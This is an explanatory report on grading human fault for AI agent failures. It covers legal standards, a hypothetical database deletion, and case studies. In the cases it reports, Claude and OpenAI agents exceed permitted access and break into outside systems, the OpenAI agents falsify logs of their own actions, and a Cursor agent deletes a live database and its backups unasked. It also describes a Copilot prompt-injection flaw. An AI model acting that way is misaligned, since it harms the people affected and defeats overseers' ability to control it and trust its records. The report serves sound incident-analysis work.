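# Negligence in deploying AI agents: how to judge whether a security failure came from malice, incompetence or organisational neglect

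## The difference between malice, recklessness, negligence, incompetence and neglect

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or code, beyond producing text for a person to read. A chatbot can explain how to tidy a customer database, while an agent with access to the database can change or delete the records itself. When an agent leaks data, deletes records or breaks into another organisation's systems, an investigator, an employer, a regulator or sometimes a jury has to judge the people behind it. Those people may have meant harm, seen the danger and gone ahead, or missed a danger that others would have seen. They may also have lacked the skill for the job, or worked in an organisation where nobody was responsible for the risk. Everyday speech calls all of these negligence, but lawyers and accident investigators distinguish them because sabotage, knowing risk-taking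 and poor training call for different responses even when the damage is the same.

### Why an agent's action leads back to people

According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, two settings determine most of what an agent can do. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The developer, the organisation that built the model or the agent product, makes some of the choices behind these settings. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, decides its tasks and permissions and whether anyone watches it. A company that deploys an agent it built is both. Under the framework, deployers remain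 accountable for what their agents do, though the framework is guidance for companies and not law.

The agent is not a legal person, so a victim cannot sue it or collect money from it, but people still blame it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors short accounts of accidental harm involving generative AI, one of them about lost data, and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI system a share. The researchers then told everyone that the system could not bear fault and asked again. In between 27% and 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how one calculates the shift, its share moved at least partly to the victim or the user. Even at the lower figure, "the AI did it" is a risky initial finding, because the blame must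 then be reassigned and may fall on the person who was hurt.

Some writers doubt that someone can always be held responsible. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes an agent as working inside nested instructions from its developer and its user, and discusses the "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. If neither party can predict what the agent will do, neither fully controls it, and it becomes hard to hold either responsible. This argument is strong in criminal law, where a prosecutor usually has to prove a guilty state of mind, but much weaker in negligence. Someone who gives an agent the power to delete every customer record can be negligent without foreseeing when or why the agent will delete them. Och (2026), writing as a litigator in *Negligence & AI*, expects courts to ask whether a reasonable party should have anticipated that category of risk.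 She describes AI negligence cases as disputes about human judgment in designing, deploying, monitoring and constraining the system.

### The grades of fault

Criminal law offers the sharpest definitions. The American Law Institute wrote the *Model Penal Code* as a template for US states, and it binds nobody until a legislature adopts it. It sets out four mental states. Applied to a harmful result, they are:

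- **Purpose.** The person's conscious object is to cause the result.
- **Knowledge.** The person is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it.
- **Recklessness.** The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- **Negligence.** The person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it, and the failure to notice is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

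Malice in the ordinary sense, acting in order to cause harm, corresponds to purpose. Whether someone was reckless or negligent is a question of fact that depends on whether they noticed the risk. Proof of a more serious mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less serious one. If a criminal statute doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness, so negligence is a crime only where the legislature has made it one. When an offence requires knowledge of a fact, it is enough under the Code that the person was aware of a high probability that the fact was true, unless they actually believed it was false. A manager who is nearly sure that an agent has deletion rights, and deliberately avoids checking, therefore counts as knowing that it has them.

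Civil negligence has a lower bar, with no "gross deviation" in it. In California, jurors hear that it is a failure to use reasonable care, whether by acting or by failing to act, in the words of the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), part of the state's standard civil jury instructions. A claimant has to prove four elements, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out for members of the US Congress:

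- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of it.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered an injury that the law recognises. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue, which matters a good deal when the harm is a missing database.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them was direct enough. Typically that means an injury the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.

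All four elements have to be present, so a company can be very careless with an agent's permissions and still owe no compensation if no harm results.

Gross negligence sits between ordinary negligence and recklessness. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025) defines it as taking no care at all, or falling very far below the standard of a careful person. Most courts treat it as different from ordinary negligence only in degree. The distinction still matters because a signed waiver may release a defendant from liability for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence. A Massachusetts model jury instruction titled *Gross Negligence*, used mostly in wrongful-death cases, describes it as a failure to use even slight care and does not require the claimant to prove intent or recklessness.

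Legal definitions of "reckless" differ. Under the Model Penal Code, a substantial risk is enough. The council's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* (2025), written for elder-abuse cases, requires the defendant to have known that harm was highly probable. An engineer who knowingly ran a one-in-ten chance of wiping a database might be reckless under the first definition but probably not under the second. An assessor who writes "reckless" in a report should therefore say which definition applies.

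### Why doing one's best is no defence

Incompetence does not appear among these grades because the law does not judge negligence by the defendant's own ability. The rule goes back to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837 that Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard* reprints. Menlove had stacked hay near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's cottages. For five weeks people warned him that it could catch fire, but he was insured and said he would chance it. The hay ignited and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since a man should not be liable for lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal rejected that rule as "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual" and held that the test was the caution of a person of ordinary prudence.

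This is the objective standard. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the classic defence of it in 1881: a man born hasty and awkward may be forgiven in heaven, but his slips trouble his neighbours as much as if they came from guilty neglect. (Menlove himself is an odd mascot for the incompetent. He had heard the warnings and decided to gamble, which looks more like recklessness than a shortage of wits.)

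Courts do make allowances for children and for some physical disabilities, but they still expect people to compensate for their limitations. In 1942 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court denied damages to a blind salesman who had fallen into a trench, because he had been walking without a cane, a guide dog or a companion. It is fair to expect the same of a company that does not understand agent permissions, because it can hire someone who does or keep the agent away from live data.

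The standard of care is higher for skilled work. Someone who takes on a paramedic's work must have a paramedic's ordinary skill, and *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing fault for AI harms, extends this principle to professional AI developers, whose care must match their knowledge. Incompetence therefore explains why a person fell short but does not excuse it. It is also a reason to examine the conduct of whoever gave that person the job.

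### One deletion, six explanations

An engineer at a hypothetical company that sells appointment software to dental clinics sets an agent to merge duplicate customer records. He gives it a credential, the digital key that determines what an account may do, that lets it delete anything in the live database. This is far more access than the job needs. Overnight the agent mistakes 40,000 genuine customer records for duplicates and deletes them. Suppose these facts stay the same and only the engineer's reason for giving the agent that credential changes.

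1. **Blameless accident.** The cloud provider's console listed the credential as unable to delete, and a trial on a copy of the database agreed. Both were wrong, through a fault on the provider's side that no customer could have detected. A careful engineer would have done the same.
2. **Error.** The console was right. The engineer meant to pick a narrow credential and clicked on the line below it. His plan was sound and his hand slipped. Whether this is also negligence in law is arguable: careful people slip, but a jury might think that a careful person looks twice before handing over a key to live data.
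3. **Incompetence.** He picked the credential deliberately, believing that permission to edit records did not include permission to delete them. He had never worked with database permissions, and he was doing his honest best.
4. **Negligence.** He understood permissions perfectly well. The credential was left over from an earlier project and lay to hand, and it never occurred to him to check what it allowed.
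5. **Recklessness.** He checked. He saw that it allowed deletion, and he knew that the agent had deleted genuine records in a trial the week before. A narrower credential would have taken two days to arrive. He used this one and hoped.
6. **Malice.** He checked, saw that it allowed deletion, and chose it because he wanted the records gone. The company had passed him over for promotion, and a blundering agent made good cover.

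The agent's log could be identical in all six versions, with the same calls to the same database at the same times. An assessor can use the log to establish what the agent did. To tell the versions apart and grade anyone's fault, the assessor also needs evidence about the people involved, such as the provider's fault report, the engineer's training record, the result of last week's trial or a message to a friend.

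Some neighbouring categories are also closer than the list suggests. A civil court would treat an incompetent engineer and a negligent one the same, since both fell below the standard of a reasonably careful engineer. The distinction matters afterwards, because training would help the incompetent engineer but do little for a colleague who already knew how permissions work. A negligent engineer would become reckless by looking, seeing the risk and going ahead anyway. This gives people a perverse incentive not to look, which the Code's rule about high probability only partly removes.

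Suppose the company's security team had reported over-broad credentials eight months earlier, but the report went into a queue and no one was ever assigned to act on it. The engineer may still have made only a slip. The larger failing is above him and can fairly be called "organisational neglect", meaning a failure to give a known or knowable risk an owner, resources, checks or follow-up. The term describes a cause, not a grade of fault, and no court will enter judgment for it. To reach a legal finding, the assessor has to ask the same questions about the managers as about the engineer. Managers who never read a report they should have read may have been negligent, while managers who read it, understood it and put it off to save money may have been reckless.

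Whether eight months of inaction amounts to gross negligence is harder to judge. Under the Massachusetts instruction, jurors may add several failures together and consider whether the defendant, which can be a company, persisted in a clearly negligent course of conduct over a noticeable period. The neglected queue fits that description fairly well. California case law suggests otherwise, at least where the claimant has signed a waiver. In those cases, failing to guard against a dangerous condition, or to warn of it, is typically not gross negligence, but actively concealing a known risk can be.

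### Hanlon's razor as a starting point

Many engineers start with Hanlon's razor: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." The saying comes from a 1980 collection of jokes about Murphy's law. Ballantyne and Ditto (2021) believed their paper, *Hanlon's Razor*, was the first direct philosophical examination of it. They read it as a presumption that evidence can defeat, meant for cases where malice and stupidity are both plausible.

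There is a decent case for Hanlon's razor, because it counters a tendency to assume bad motives. Ballantyne and Ditto review experiments in which people assumed that their opponents acted from self-interest, or took the worst of several possible motives to be the main one. Someone who has just lost their data is prone to do the same.

They also find that the case for Hanlon's razor is limited. Nobody has shown that stupidity is a more common cause than malice across the situations in which people use the saying. Some errors come from both bad motives and bad thinking. And a person who knows that the investigator follows the razor has good reason to feign incompetence to protect a reputation for honesty. For example, a malicious engineer would benefit from claiming to have misunderstood the permissions.

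The words "adequately explained" cause a further problem in agent incidents. Stupidity adequately explains the deletion log in all six versions, so an assessor who stops there will never find the other causes. The razor also allows only two explanations, both about individuals. The reckless engineer fits neither, since he understood the risk but did not want the records gone. The neglected queue does not fit either, because it was not anyone's state of mind. Ballantyne and Ditto reduce this problem by reading "malice" to include unwarranted self-interest and "stupidity" to include circumstances that lead good reasoners astray. On that reading, recklessness for profit would count as malice, which is the confusion that the legal grades exist to prevent. The razor is useful at the start of an investigation, as a reason not to accuse anyone yet, but it should be set aside once there is evidence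 about who knew what.

### Cause, fault and payment

Arguments about incidents often go wrong because people confuse three questions: what caused the failure, who was at fault, and who must pay.

A failure can have many causes without anyone being at fault. In the blameless version, the causes include the provider's faulty console and the agent's poor judgment about duplicates, but nobody at the software company did anything wrong. A person or organisation is at fault only if their conduct fell short. Someone who is not at fault may still have to pay. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself, and under strict liability a defendant pays without proof of anyone's fault. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that an employer is ordinarily not liable for wrongs an employee commits outside the scope of the job. If a court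 saw the malicious engineer's revenge that way, and the company had no failings of its own, the clinics could be left with a claim only against the engineer, the poorest defendant, even though this is the worst conduct in the list.

Nguyen and colleagues use a $100,000 loss to show how far payment can differ from fault. In their example, a jury finds the victim 1% at fault, a wealthy defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. If each defendant pays only its own share, the wealthy one owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect $99,000 from the wealthy defendant alone. Under strict contributory negligence, the victim's own 1% bars the claim. Because the findings of fault are the same in all three cases, a large settlement is poor evidence of serious wrongdoing, and a small one does not show that an organisation behaved well.

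### The order of an assessment

The assessor first reconstructs the incident, then works out who owed a duty to whom, what those parties knew or should have known, and whether they took matching care. Testing for intent or concealment is worthwhile only after these steps, because by then the innocent explanations are specific enough to check. The assessor then judges the individuals, distinguishing honest error, risky conduct and reckless conduct as a "just culture" policy would, before judging the organisation that set their work. Finally, the assessor considers what courts and regulators do with the result.

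## Establishing what happened and who should investigate

Some of the evidence about an agent incident is kept only for a limited time. For example, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing. The first step is therefore to suspend routine deletion, at the deployer and at every supplier whose systems the agent touched, before anyone debates the causes.

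### What to secure and what it proves

The deletion at the dental-software company showed that the agent's log is not enough to judge how far anyone was at fault, so the assessor should secure several kinds of record.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent activity log | Which records the agent deleted, when, and through which tool | Why the agent had the power to delete them |
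| Permissions in force | What the credential allowed that night | Whether anyone knew |
| Configuration changes | Who widened the access or switched off a check, and when | The person's reason |
| Alerts and responses | Whether a warning went out, whom it reached and what they did | Whether they understood it |
| Risk approvals | Who accepted the risk, and on what description of it | Whether the description was accurate |
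| Staff messages | What people noticed or worried about beforehand | What they said aloud, or never wrote down |

Permissions are the easiest evidence to lose, because the people responding to an incident usually revoke the agent's access first. The settings page then shows a safe configuration that was not in place at the time of the failure. Responders should export the settings before changing them. Approvals are worth reading together with their attachments, because a manager who approved "tidying duplicates" may not have known that the agent could delete records. Messages are the best evidence of what people were thinking, but also the easiest to misread. "This thing is going to eat the database" could be a warning or a joke, and it helps to check whether the writer then did anything about it.

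### A timeline of what each person could see

To judge fault, the assessor has to know when each event became visible and to whom, as well as when it happened. Each entry in the timeline should therefore give when the event occurred, when a system recorded it, who could have opened that record, and who did.

Suppose the agent deletes twelve genuine records in a trial on Tuesday afternoon. A dashboard shows the deletions on Wednesday morning, and an automatic email goes to a shared mailbox. The engineer starts the live run on Wednesday night. On Thursday a tester opens the email and messages him. If an investigator lists only the events, the engineer looks reckless because he started a live run after a failed trial. The fuller timeline shows that he could have seen the warning before the run, but not that he did. Unless the dashboard's access log shows that he opened it, the evidence points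 towards negligence at most.

Timeline entries should use the words and numbers people had at the time. "Dashboard shows 12 deletions" is a fair entry, but "first sign of the disaster" is not, because nobody knew then that a disaster would follow. Clocks on different systems show different times and staff work in different time zones, so the assessor should convert all times to one standard and mark any that are estimates.

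### Sorting the causes

The next question is why the agent acted as it did. Investigators in aviation and other safety-critical fields treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. Ezell and colleagues apply this approach to AI agents and sort the causes into three classes.

System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to each job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it received, including any hostile instructions planted in a web page or an email. Cognitive errors come last in the chain, when the agent misses an input, misunderstands it, chooses badly, or carries out a sound choice wrongly. Ezell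 and colleagues use "cognitive" for observable flaws in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that it has a human-like mind.

In the dental example, mistaking genuine customers for duplicates is an error of understanding. The over-broad credential is a contextual factor, and scaffolding that allows a mass deletion without confirmation is a system factor. These classes can overlap, but each calls for a different repair and often involves a different party.

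The framework also links these causes to the information that investigators need:

- **Activity logs** should cover the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with timestamps. They should include reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a task before acting.
- **System documentation and access** means the exact version, a history of changes and, in serious cases, access to the model itself so that investigators can rerun the incident.
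- **Tool information** covers what each tool allowed, how the agent gained access to it, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the event.

Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include the less sensitive material and that developers and deployers keep the rest for investigators who request it. Their case study concerns a flaw, reported by researchers in 2025, that could let an outsider extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. From the public advisories alone, Ezell and colleagues could conclude only that Copilot may have failed to distinguish hostile instructions from legitimate ones, or may have identified them and complied anyway. Detailed logs and reasoning traces could help investigators determine which happened.

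Assessing negligence requires adding supervision and the organisation to the framework. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, an aviation scheme that the paper cites, has a separate level for each, but the three classes for agents have no such levels. The classification counts an excessive permission as a contextual factor but does not record who approved it or who had warned against it. The assessor has to add that information from the approvals, alerts and messages.

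### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

The agent's own explanation is not a reliable substitute for this work. When asked, the agent will usually produce a fluent account, perhaps with an apology, but the model composes it afterwards from the text available to it, so it may not match what caused the deletion. A leading question may be enough to produce a confession. Reasoning traces are better evidence because the model generates them before it acts, though Ezell and colleagues warn that even these do not always reflect the process behind the action.

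On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Because the models' reasoning regularly referred to a simulation, Anthropic said they appeared to have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise, and it called the incidents closer to operational failures. In a later assessment, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

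Its researchers had tested the account in several ways. They reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model's behaviour did not meaningfully change until the evidence became unambiguous. They also showed single outputs from the incident, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model answered direct questions inconsistently, and it admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the reply.

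The correction affects who might be at fault. If a badly configured test had simply misled the models, the inquiry would centre on whoever set it up. Anthropic now thinks the models also tended to explain away evidence that stood in the way of the task, so the inquiry must also cover the people who trained and tested them. Anthropic still believes isolating the tests as intended would have prevented the incidents.

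### Logs that the agent could change

A log that the agent could not write to is better evidence than a confession. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI left their permitted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In at least 96 of them, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They saw no agent succeed in erasing its history afterwards, but they could not rule it out because good tampering might leave no trace.

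The investigators also relied on a copy of the agents' messages to one another, which OpenAI made on July 20. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights by July 19 on machines running the system that stored the messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

The remedy is to copy each log entry, as soon as it is written, to a place the agent cannot reach, such as a separate account where its credentials do not work and stored entries cannot be edited. Investigators can also check the log against other organisations' records. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on July 13, and OpenAI's transcripts are consistent with that.

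Even an unaltered record can be incomplete. For its July disclosure, Anthropic had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access and included a fourth incident. Staff noticed these runs only in August, while gathering material for outside investigators. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

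### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry at OpenAI is a good case for studying how the terms of access shape a finding. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29 and began with two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of model use for the analysis.

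During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the larger set for the third visit. To check it, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had sent them, and estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

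OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated this model and that its own researchers had no access either. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. According to Wijk and colleagues, the report notes any other removals that were important to their conclusions.

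Many transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators checked what they could, but were not confident that they would have noticed if the model had lied to them.

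The agreement excluded the agents' earlier conduct in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and its internal investigation and planned remedies. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. All seven agreed questions concern the models, their instructions or the test, and none covers who approved the test or who saw the warnings.

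For those matters, the main published source is OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes it as the fuller account of events before and after the attack. In the report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, but it left out the specific prompt its researchers had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of how its managers acted.

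Critics called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. They asked why the inquiry had skipped the period when agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, and they objected to using an implicated model to read the evidence. One argued that the work was not independent at all, because OpenAI could redact the report and would decide whether to invite the same people again.

The investigators see the exercise as an excellent precedent. OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still running, answered their questions and handed over more data when they asked. They say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI assistance. They also admit that knowing their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

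That admission supports the critics' worry about dependence. Still, the evidence grew from 285 transcripts to about 1,300 because outsiders said the first set was inadequate. The result is fairly strong evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but almost no evidence of how well OpenAI managed the risk.

METR had asked for much more in late July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted developers to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead the investigation of the most serious ones, or at least review it in depth. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They would try to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's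 remedy would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Internal, commissioned and statutory investigators

An internal team can start within the hour and knows the systems, so it has to secure the evidence. But it may have to judge its own managers, and Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Many engineering teams hold a blameless review, which assigns no personal fault so that people will speak candidly. Such a review is a good source on causes, but it does not clear anyone of fault.

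A commissioned investigator comes from outside the company but works on terms the company has agreed to. These terms vary widely, as METR's dealings with Anthropic show. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a company risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything, though it redacted nothing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reported for a Ukrainian news site, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that the company also gave up its veto. It may now require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or material under attorney-client privilege, and METR may say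 publicly whether it finds the redactions justified.

Even under better terms, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR could tell readers about the redactions, so they can discount the conclusions. Besides these risk assessments, Anthropic agreed to an eight-week investigation of the four Claude incidents. The parties can extend it, and it includes access to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents. Before relying on any commissioned report, an assessor should find out who chose the questions and the dates, who selected the records and who could change the text.

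A statutory investigator gets its powers from legislation and can investigate without being invited. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, can subpoena documents and witnesses. One critic of the OpenAI inquiry wanted similar access. But the board's job is to prevent future accidents, and federal law bars the use of its conclusions about cause in lawsuits for damages, so the parties must prove fault separately. Not all official investigators have such powers. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that reviewed major hacks, could not issue subpoenas and depended on cooperation.

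An internal review is usually enough for a minor incident, as long as nobody who approved the deployment leads it. If the agent harmed outsiders, or if senior managers may be at fault, someone who does not answer to those managers should make the judgment.

### When lawyers commission the report

American companies often have their lawyers hire the investigator, hoping to withhold the report from people who sue them. Attorney-client privilege may protect the report if it is a confidential communication made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine may protect it if the company or its representatives prepared it because they expected litigation.

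A 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One shows how a company can lose that protection. In July 2019 the bank disclosed a data breach affecting about 106 million people. It already had an incident-response contract with Mandiant, a security firm. After discovering the breach, the bank and its outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services, now under the lawyers' direction. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. Capital One refused to hand it over, citing the work-product doctrine.

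A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand the report over, and a district judge upheld the order. They asked whether Mandiant would have produced a substantially similar report without the prospect of litigation, and the bank could not show that it wouldn't have. The work had barely changed from the earlier contract, and the bank had classed Mandiant's retainer as a business expense, not a legal one. It had also given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. Target had fared better in 2015. It had run one investigation for ordinary business purposes and another to inform its lawyers, and a federal court in Minnesota protected most of the material from the second.

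A company may have sound legal reasons for withholding its lawyers' report, so a refusal to share it is poor evidence of guilt. The legal protections for the report don't cover the underlying facts, so an assessor can still ask for the logs, settings, approvals and messages that existed before anyone called a lawyer.

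## Who owed a duty: developer, vendor, deployer, infrastructure provider and user

Once the timeline shows what happened, the assessor can ask whose job it was to prevent it. An agent usually depends on products from several companies. One may train the model and another may build the agent around it, and both count as developers. Either becomes a vendor when it sells its product. An infrastructure provider runs the servers and databases on which the agent acts, often without knowing that an agent is involved. The user is the person who instructs the agent, typically an employee of the deployer.

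California starts from a broad duty of care. Everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Courts narrow such rules, though, especially for purely economic losses, and the parties' contracts may then matter more than negligence law.

### Four questions for every party

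The assessor begins by listing every party whose decision could have changed the outcome, including companies that have made no public statement. The people harmed belong on the list too, because a court may reduce their compensation if they were careless themselves. The assessor then asks four things about each party:

- **What did it control?** The best evidence is a setting that the party could have changed without anyone else's consent, such as a permission, an approval step or a backup schedule.
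- **What did it know?** Earlier incidents, customer complaints and the party's own documentation all count.
- **What could it have prevented cheaply?** A rough answer is enough for now, since the cost of precautions needs an analysis of its own.
- **What had it promised?** Contracts, technical documentation and advertising may all contain promises. A contract can create an obligation where negligence law would recognise none, and it can also cap what a party has to pay.

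Next to each answer, the assessor should record who was owed the obligation. A hosting company has obligations to its customer but may have none to the customer's own customers, whom it has never dealt with. The answers are evidence for a legal judgment and shouldn't be added up into a score. If an answer is missing, the assessor knows which document to ask for next.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

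PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted PocketOS's data. On April 24, 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it used a different credential, which PocketOS had created for managing web domains, to delete the live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

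PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, but not his own company, in a post the following day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The "confession" is weak evidence, like any explanation an agent composes afterwards. Even the safety rule the agent quoted was about version-control commands and did not mention databases.

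Railway published its own account a few days later. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab agreed with Crane about the sequence of events but not about Railway's access credentials, called tokens. Crane had written that every Railway token carried full powers and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered narrower tokens, including one limited to a single project and environment, but PocketOS's token covered its entire account. He conceded that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required.

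These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A project token limits where a credential works. Abdelwahab also described a system with finer permissions for outside apps, but did not describe an ordinary token that could only change domains. If PocketOS's domain work concerned its live service, even a project token might have been able to delete the live database. PocketOS's settings and Railway's documentation from that week should settle this.

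The timing of the recovery is also disputed, or at least unclear. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, by Monday, April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had needed only 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

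Both figures can be right, because Crane counted from the deletion and Cooper from their conversation. It is less clear when Cooper learned of the deletion. Crane told ABC News that Cooper had stepped in the moment he found out, but Crane wrote in his original post that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted a reply from Cooper. An assessor would want to see those messages. Railway says it kept separate off-site backups for disasters, so an assessor would also want to know why the customer waited more than a day to hear that those backups could help.

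### What the map shows

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have read | Cheap precaution | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, deployer | Where it kept the token, what the agent could read, its own backups | Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a storage volume deletes its backups | A recent copy of the data with another provider | Its service to the rental firms |
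| Cursor, developer of the agent | The agent's standing instructions and approval steps | A serious bug in its planning mode, which a team member acknowledged in December 2025 | A person's approval before any deletion | Guardrails that "can stop" destructive actions |
| Anthropic, developer of the model | How the model behaves when a task goes wrong | Not established | Not established | Not established |
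| Railway, infrastructure provider | Token types, deletion delays, off-site backups | Users' requests for narrower tokens | A delay on deletions by software | Backups that protect against data loss |

The entries for Cursor are based on Crane's account. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company by the time Railway recovered the data.

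The most damaging fact for Railway is that it had already built the missing precaution. When a person deleted a storage volume through Railway's dashboard, the customer had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion requested by software took effect at once. Abdelwahab had explained how the delay worked in an earlier engineering post, so the precaution was already known before the incident.

After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software, delayed the deletion of backups as well, and promised to review how it presents its tokens. The change has confused at least one user. In a support thread from the summer, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported a fault because deleted volumes were still visible, and admitted to repeating the command. US federal courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, since that would discourage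 companies from making repairs. That rule doesn't cover the delay on the dashboard, which was there before the incident.

PocketOS's weakest point is its backups. Crane can fairly say that he did not know the token's powers and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. That doesn't explain why PocketOS had no recent copy of its data outside Railway, when its customers could not operate without that data. A business that depends on backups might reasonably be expected to look for the warning about them, even if it was buried in Railway's documentation, as Crane complains.

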